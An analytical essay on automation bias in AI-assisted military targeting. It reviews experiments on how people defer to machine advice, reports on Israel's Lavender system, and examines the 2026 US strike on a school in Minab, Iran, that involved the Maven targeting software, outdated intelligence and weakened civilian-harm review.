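Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

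Participants changed their answers about 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. The evidence is thin for the group with the most background, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. These rates also measure reliance rather than bias, because changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

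Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

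In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3 per cent of cases. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, and online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. A human appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box changed people's minds 65.1 per cent of the time.

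These participants could not check the advice against the picture, which contained no trace of the missing symbol, and on average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their own memory. Deferring to a competent adviser would have been sensible, but nobody had given them evidence that this one was competent. People in the aircraft task could at least look at the wings. A commander whose only evidence about the motorcyclist is a score of 0.87 is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that theirs does not resemble real military procedures.

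### Cadets and radiologists

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 participants in the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made no significant difference.

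This is encouraging. The researchers suggest that military education may be responsible, but their design cannot show that because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years before the cadets. They also got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, about what guessing would produce, against 77 per cent for the cadets. The gap in the main results remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

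Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. There is reason to doubt this, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. A cadet who kept her answer in such a round had not rejected any advice. Four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received AI advice about 524 times (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis covers 516 trials, which is close to that number.

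Experienced professionals can be far more deferential than these cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. All of them had the image in front of them and were trained to read it, so being able to check an output does not ensure that people will.

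Reviewers may even become worse at catching errors when a system performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 100 of every 1,000 targets wrong and wary reviewers catch 70 of them, leaving 30. An improved system gets only 40 wrong, but its reviewers have come to trust it and catch only eight, leaving 32, two more than before.

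### Serving personnel

By contrast, the largest study of serving personnel found no evidence of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system. The study included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

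The finding undermines the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But people who prefer human sources to software may still miss the software's mistakes. If participants approved 90 per cent of mistaken targets when an officer proposed them and 80 per cent when a system did, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve most of the system's mistakes. To test whether participants can tell good recommendations from bad ones, researchers would have to include both correct and incorrect recommendations.

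A right answer is harder to define when the question is how to weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. The cadets then chose how far to sacrifice soldiers or civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant advised minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. When it then advised minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

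Cadets changed 49 per cent of their answers after advice from the robot and 48 per cent after advice from the human. Some may have reconsidered only because they were asked again, as no group answered repeatedly without advice. The result is still worrying for proportionality. If a commander's sense of what is excessive depends on the last advice he received, whoever decides what the system displays last has a good deal of influence over him.

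Other soldiers may ignore the software. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and its findings suggest that people sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. A reviewer who ignores every output is no better at finding the system's errors than one who accepts every output.

### What explanations change

In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. Explainable AI features also encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations, according to the abstract. Results elsewhere are less favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into clinicians' work. Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that simplistic or confusing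 explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

These findings are compatible because an explanation can make people more willing to follow a system without making them better at judging it.

| Invented case | Correct recommendations accepted | Mistaken recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 50 |
| An explanation that reassures | 90 | 70 |
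| An explanation that helps people check | 90 | 20 |

Both explanations reduce aversion equally, as measured by how often people accept correct advice. But with the reassuring one, reviewers let through 20 more mistaken targets, while with the other they stop 30. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the reviewer can verify, such as the date of the report behind the label "depot". A paragraph saying that the building "matches known storage patterns" gives her nothing to look up.

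Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. This supports having an analyst write down her own judgment first. But Holbrook's participants had also committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still changed it. An analyst who has written "probably a bakery" also needs evidence she can return to when the software contradicts her.

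### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of reviewers deferring to a targeting system in war is +972 Magazine's April 2024 report on Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers also said that early in the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent to be correct, after which the army authorised wide use of Lavender's lists.

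A 10 per cent error rate among selected people is more informative than an overall accuracy figure. If it held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 did not belong to an armed group. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate would have changed whenever someone lowered the threshold to produce more names. The check that produced the rate was also only as reliable as the records staff used to decide who was a member.

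The Israeli military denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and says that analysts must examine each target independently. It is describing its rules, whereas the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if analysts broke the rules or interpreted them as requiring very little. Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post article. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. They do not set out the evidence, since Israel's use of these systems is outside their subject. Even if they are right about the confidence levels, that does not show how long analysts spent on each name.

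The review logs, the sample used for the accuracy check, and the number of names that analysts rejected would help to settle the matter, but none of these is public. It is also unclear how much work came before the 20-second check. A final check can reasonably be that short if another analyst has already spent a day on the file. If it was the only human examination, it was far too short to verify much, since a person reading 240 words a minute can read only 80 words in that time.

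The workload alone does not explain such haste, because checking 50 names at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. The officer may have had many other duties, but his superiors could presumably have given him more time if they had considered the check important. The magazine's sources also described constant pressure to supply more targets.

This kind of pressure may explain why Israeli personnel were warier in the experiments, where no superior was demanding more targets, than these officers say they were in the war. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures direct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them, and automation bias is the wrong name for it. War on the Rocks (2026) likewise blames institutions that value tempo and apparent certainty over deliberation. It adds that the software may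 narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice. A reviewer could then reject a bad suggestion but couldn't argue for a better option that the software had left out.

### The hours that review takes

The time needed to review 1,000 targets in a day depends almost entirely on what counts as a review.

| Time per target | Total reviewing time | People working at every hour of the day | People working one eight-hour shift each |
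|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for less than a quarter of the day | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |

A large armed force can find 125 reviewers, though perhaps not 125 who know the area and can read the imagery. Some would have to work at night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An hour of review at night may therefore be less useful than one during the day.

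Preparing targets in advance loosens the constraint considerably. Ten reviewers who each examine eight files a day would complete 8,000 in 100 working days, enough for eight days of strikes at this pace. On the day of the attack, someone would still have to check that nothing had changed. Five minutes might be enough to check a fixed site with recent imagery, but not a building that nobody had looked at for years.

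Careful review also does not limit the total destruction. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with Yuval Shany, points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every target. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Reviewers could examine each target properly and correctly approve it while the total destruction grew far beyond what was possible before. Among other remedies, he suggests presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Dorsey's concern about casualty cut-offs would also apply to such a threshold.

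### Telling review from habit

The simplest measure of review is how often reviewers reject a target, but a team that reviews carefully and one that doesn't can have the same rejection rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and two teams each reject 50, or 5 per cent. The careful team rejects 40 of the wrong targets, so ten remain among the 950 it approves. The other team rejects files at random to look diligent, so it catches only two or three of the wrong targets and approves the other 47 or so.

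Planting errors would distinguish these teams, because the careful one should catch about 80 per cent of them and the other about 5 per cent. The test must also include files without errors, because a team that rejected everything would catch every error. The planted errors should be about as rare as errors are in real work. In the radiology experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, which might have made an attentive reader suspicious.

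What happens after someone objects also matters. A force could record how often an objection led it to cancel a strike, choose a smaller weapon, wait for another source or correct the database. If analysts raised 200 objections in a year and none changed anything, either the objections were all poor or they were being ignored, and an outside reviewer could read a sample to find out which. A year with no objections would be harder to interpret, because the targets may have been excellent or the analysts may have learned that objecting hurt their careers.

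Surveys of officers' trust in AI cannot replace these measures. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a survey experiment with officers at two war colleges to study what shapes trust in AI within the US military. Such surveys reach people more senior than cadets, but an officer may say he distrusts software and still approve its suggestions when busy.

The main public accounts of Lavender, Habsora and Maven give none of these figures. The Israeli military lists the checks that analysts must make but does not say how often they reject a suggestion. The information officials have released about Maven mostly concerns its speed, its users and the number of targets. Armed forces may keep better records internally.

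## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission and officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry attribute the strike to the United States. The officials also say that staff had entered the site into Maven as a military target.

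Those officials spoke anonymously because the Pentagon has not released the inquiry's findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest version of their account. Zee News and Hindustan Times credit the same details to Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm the account. The UN mission published its findings under its own name in September.

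### The attack

US officials said that strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A Minab resident who had been in touch with four people with direct knowledge of the attack told Amnesty that school staff began asking parents to collect their children at about 10 a.m. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. If these times are right, the staff had recognised the danger about 45 minutes before the missiles hit.

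Jeremy Scahill of the investigative outlet Drop Site News relayed a preschool teacher's account in an NPR interview, WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The first explosion shattered the preschool's windows, and another strike quickly followed. When she led her five- and six-year-old pupils outside, the school was in flames. Zee News reports that weapons analysts later identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

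Sources disagree about how many people died. Drop Site counted at least 156, among them 120 children and 26 teachers. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, Military Times reported a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), published in July by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, also gives 168.

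The UN mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in the Minab strike and a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports 22 deaths in Lamerd, which would leave 156 for Minab and match Drop Site's count. But *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Lamerd strike "killed or injured" 22 people. If some of them survived, the mission's figure for Minab would be higher than 156.

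### From naval compound to first-day target

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' navy. Amnesty concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. The Los Angeles Times reports that separate walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

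Accounts differ on what remained next door. Military Times places the school fewer than 100 yards from a long-standing Guard naval installation. Iranian authorities say the military complex moved out of the city about 14 years ago, according to *UN Mission Finds Crimes Against Humanity in Iran Crackdown*, a summary by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. Being next to a naval base would not make the school a military objective, but the base's presence would affect what the attackers could lawfully have hit nearby.

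The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site kept its old classification as a Guard facility in US records. In March, people briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg reported in June that one analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The remarks concerned physical modifications, so they may not have identified the building as a school.

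The officials said that in late February 2026 the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and that the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. It is unclear from that wording whether the software ranked the site highly or people selected it using the software.

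The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included checking how they fitted the operation's aims. The officials said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Their figure is for preparing lists, so it does not show how long anyone spent verifying the school.

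After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, cutting staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. The officials said that no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few remained and partly because of a decision to keep them out of planning. Such a review, which had become routine but was never mandatory, might have helped.

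A review might have saved the school. The reviewer would have mapped the civilian surroundings and estimated how many non-combatants were present, and a school with a website should appear on such a map. But she might have trusted the old classification of the building itself and checked only the buildings around it.

The people who launched the missiles had little chance of noticing the mistake. A bomber crew may see a bus in a yard, but a crew that launches a cruise missile from far away generally works from coordinates. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on the coordinates given.

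### The UN mission's findings and the American response

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It described the school as a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission also concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a military objective. It said this went beyond negligence because US forces had directed the strikes at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

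These findings need different kinds of evidence. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, drew on 73 witnesses, satellite and video material, experts, and 75 documents from the Iranian government. She added that investigators had no access to the country (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Satellite images and witnesses can establish that the building was a school and that a check would have revealed this, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone at Central Command knew.

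Awareness matters legally because recklessness was enough for a conviction in *Galić*, but negligence was not. However, "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof at trial, and the mission's report is not legally binding.

American officials have never published their own account. In March President Trump suggested Iran might have fired the missile, saying "other nations have Tomahawks". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. NPR has separately confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

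The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report when it appeared. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that "the United States does not target civilians". But the mission accused US forces of not finding out who was in the building. A force can fail to do that without wanting to hurt a child, so denying that the United States targets civilians does not answer the accusation.

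### Whether a warning reached anyone

The mission's finding and the officials' account differ on how much people knew. The officials describe small failures that added up, with the analyst's remarks stored where the targeting database could not access them. The mission says the United States was aware of a substantial risk. If commanders had read a warning about this building and gone ahead, the strike would be far more serious than the officials suggest, but neither the mission's published wording nor the officials' description of the note shows that they did.

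Both accounts could be accurate. Officers who approve more than 1,000 targets in a hurry may know that some of the records are old and that nobody has rechecked them. They would then know that there was a risk to civilians somewhere on the list, but have no reason to single out Minab. It is hard to say whether knowing this makes them reckless about one particular school, and the same question will arise wherever a force approves targets in bulk.

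According to Reuters's summary, the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. Information about a person's whereabouts is usually recent. If the summary is right, someone probably had a new reason to consider that address shortly before the attack, and the old classification was not the only ground for the strike. The target file would show which ground the planners relied on.

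### What people could have disputed beforehand

On the officials' account, people could have challenged several of the assumptions behind the strike with information that already existed.

| Assumption | Who could have disputed it | What they needed | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site was still a Guard facility | Intelligence analysts | Satellite images, or the 2019 remarks | The remarks were in an unconnected system |
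| Few or no civilians would be inside | Civilian-harm staff | A map of schools, or the school's website | Nobody from these teams reviewed the site |
| It was worth hitting on the first day | Planners, lawyers and commanders | Evidence of what the site was used for in 2026 | Little time, and a label that seemed to settle it |
| Maven would flag an outdated record | Anyone using the software | A description of what it checked | Staff seem not to have asked, or to have got a wrong answer |

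The teachers and parents knew better than any of these people what the building was, but they could not have known that it was on a target list, so they could not dispute its classification directly. They ran the school openly, with a pitch and a website, but that could help only if somebody checked.

Checking the targets against recent images would not have taken long. If an analyst needed ten minutes to open a recent image of a fixed site and compare it with the file, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would need much longer, and an image does not always reveal a building's purpose, but a playground is an obvious reason to stop and ask what the building is used for.

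Surprise is a fair argument for striking ships and missile launchers quickly, since a slower campaign could have given Iran's forces time to scatter or fire back. But it is a weak excuse for not checking a building that could not move, had been in the database for years and had looked different since at least 2018. The United States also chose when the war would begin. Human Rights Watch's objection to manufactured time pressure applies especially strongly to this part of the planning.

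### How a missing warning became a reason

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, the officials said. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

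An analyst who believes that the software checks for old records will take the absence of a warning as evidence that a record is current. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags 16 of them and raises no false alarms, 984 records carry no warning, and four of those, or 0.4 per cent, are out of date. If the software does not check dates, all 1,000 records carry no warning, and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, are out of date. A record without a warning looks the same in both cases, so staff who wrongly believed that the software checked dates would underestimate the risk about fivefold.

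They would also be less likely to check for themselves. An analyst who thinks someone has already checked the record has a reason to spend her few minutes on something else, and the officer after her sees a file that both the software and the analyst have passed. Several people may end up confident that the record is current although none of them has checked it. This kind of automation bias differs from the kind found in the experiments with aircraft and mammograms, where the machine gave people an answer they could accept or reject.

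A lawyer would find such a belief harder to challenge than a score of 0.87, because it isn't written in the file. She would have to guess that her colleagues were relying on the absence of a warning. A simple improvement would be to display either "dates checked, no problem found" or "dates not checked" in each file, with the date of the latest image beside it. She could then object to the second message without knowing how Maven works.

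Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that what the staff had been expecting was feasible, though not that anyone had promised it to them. It also means that the absence of a flag will now be some evidence that the intelligence is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of outdated records that the functions miss, and staff who do not know that share could make the same mistake again despite the better software.

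### Stale data and the argument from opacity

According to the officials, the original error was an old classification that a person with access could read. If Maven had been a perfectly transparent model, it could have given an accurate explanation, that it treated the site as a Guard facility because the database listed it as one, but that alone would not have saved the school. A link to the record and its date might have, because anyone who saw how old the record was could have asked for a new picture.

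Arguments about technical complexity therefore explain little about this strike. A law that required only explainable models would not have addressed the strike's main cause, but the duty in Schiff's bill to tell operators about the quality of their data would have done so directly. Armed forces made such mistakes before they had machine learning, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

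The software may still have mattered. It helped staff compile a very large target list very quickly, and some of them misunderstood what it checked. Nobody has publicly explained how the site was recommended for the first day, so a model's hidden weighting may have contributed to that recommendation. The Minab strike also doesn't make the case of the man on the motorcycle less worrying, because no satellite image could have shown whether he was a fighter.

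US officials have said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict. That claim has a clear meaning when applied to Minab, so the case fits badly with the view that compliance claims become empty. The UN mission judged the claim false with regard to verification, without examining any model. Outsiders could reach that judgment because the disputed fact was visible to them. They have been much less able to test what commanders knew, and secrecy still protects the claim from challenge on that point.

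The strike poses a problem for advocates of tested reliability because an accurate model would have made no difference. Maven could have recognised every tank in Iran and still carried the wrong label for this building. A useful test would have compared a random sample of records from the target database with recent images. If six records in 200 had been out of date, a staff planning 1,000 strikes could have expected about 30 to rely on outdated records. One notorious mistake at Minab among 1,000 targets does not establish an error rate of 0.1 per cent, because a strike that destroys an empty building based on an old record may never make the news.

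Supporters of the commander's judgment can point out that people made the decisions. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, and Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, said that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". But the reasonable commander standard might excuse whoever approved the target. That person had an official classification from an intelligence agency, which is better evidence than most scouts can provide, and may not have known that an analyst had questioned it.

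Much depends on what counts as available information. The government had the 2019 remarks, but they were not in the targeting database, and anyone could visit the website. If a commander is responsible for what he could have found out by asking, he should at least have asked when somebody last looked at the target. He could not have done this personally for more than 1,000 targets, so he needed staff to do it for him. The official view barely addresses a force that removes most of those staff and then relies on the commander's judgment.

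The case supports the procedural view most strongly, because several ordinary routines might have caught the error. But the United States already had some of those routines, and they failed for reasons that better software would not fix. The reviews were optional, so planners could skip them, and a defence secretary could cut the teams. A right to object also does very little if objections go into a system that nobody consults when choosing targets. The analyst noticed a change in 2019 and recorded it, as an advocate of procedures would want, but the classification was still the same more than six years later.

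### What the Pentagon has not released

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon's inquiry began that month. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported in June that the inquiry was in its final stages. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The anonymous officials said in September that the main report had been nearly complete for months.

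*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a mid-October Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing and that it had "no updates to announce at this time". The week before, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran. Scahill told NPR in early October that the government had announced no compensation for the families.

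Without the report, outsiders cannot tell what the target record contained or how old it was, whether Maven displayed its date, or whether a model or a person put the site on the first day's list. They do not know who approved the strike, how many civilian deaths the staff expected, what the military lawyers read, or whether anybody objected. They also do not know how many of the other targets came from records just as old. Outsiders would learn more about the campaign from that number than from anything specific to Minab, and the Pentagon could publish it without revealing any locations.

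The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.
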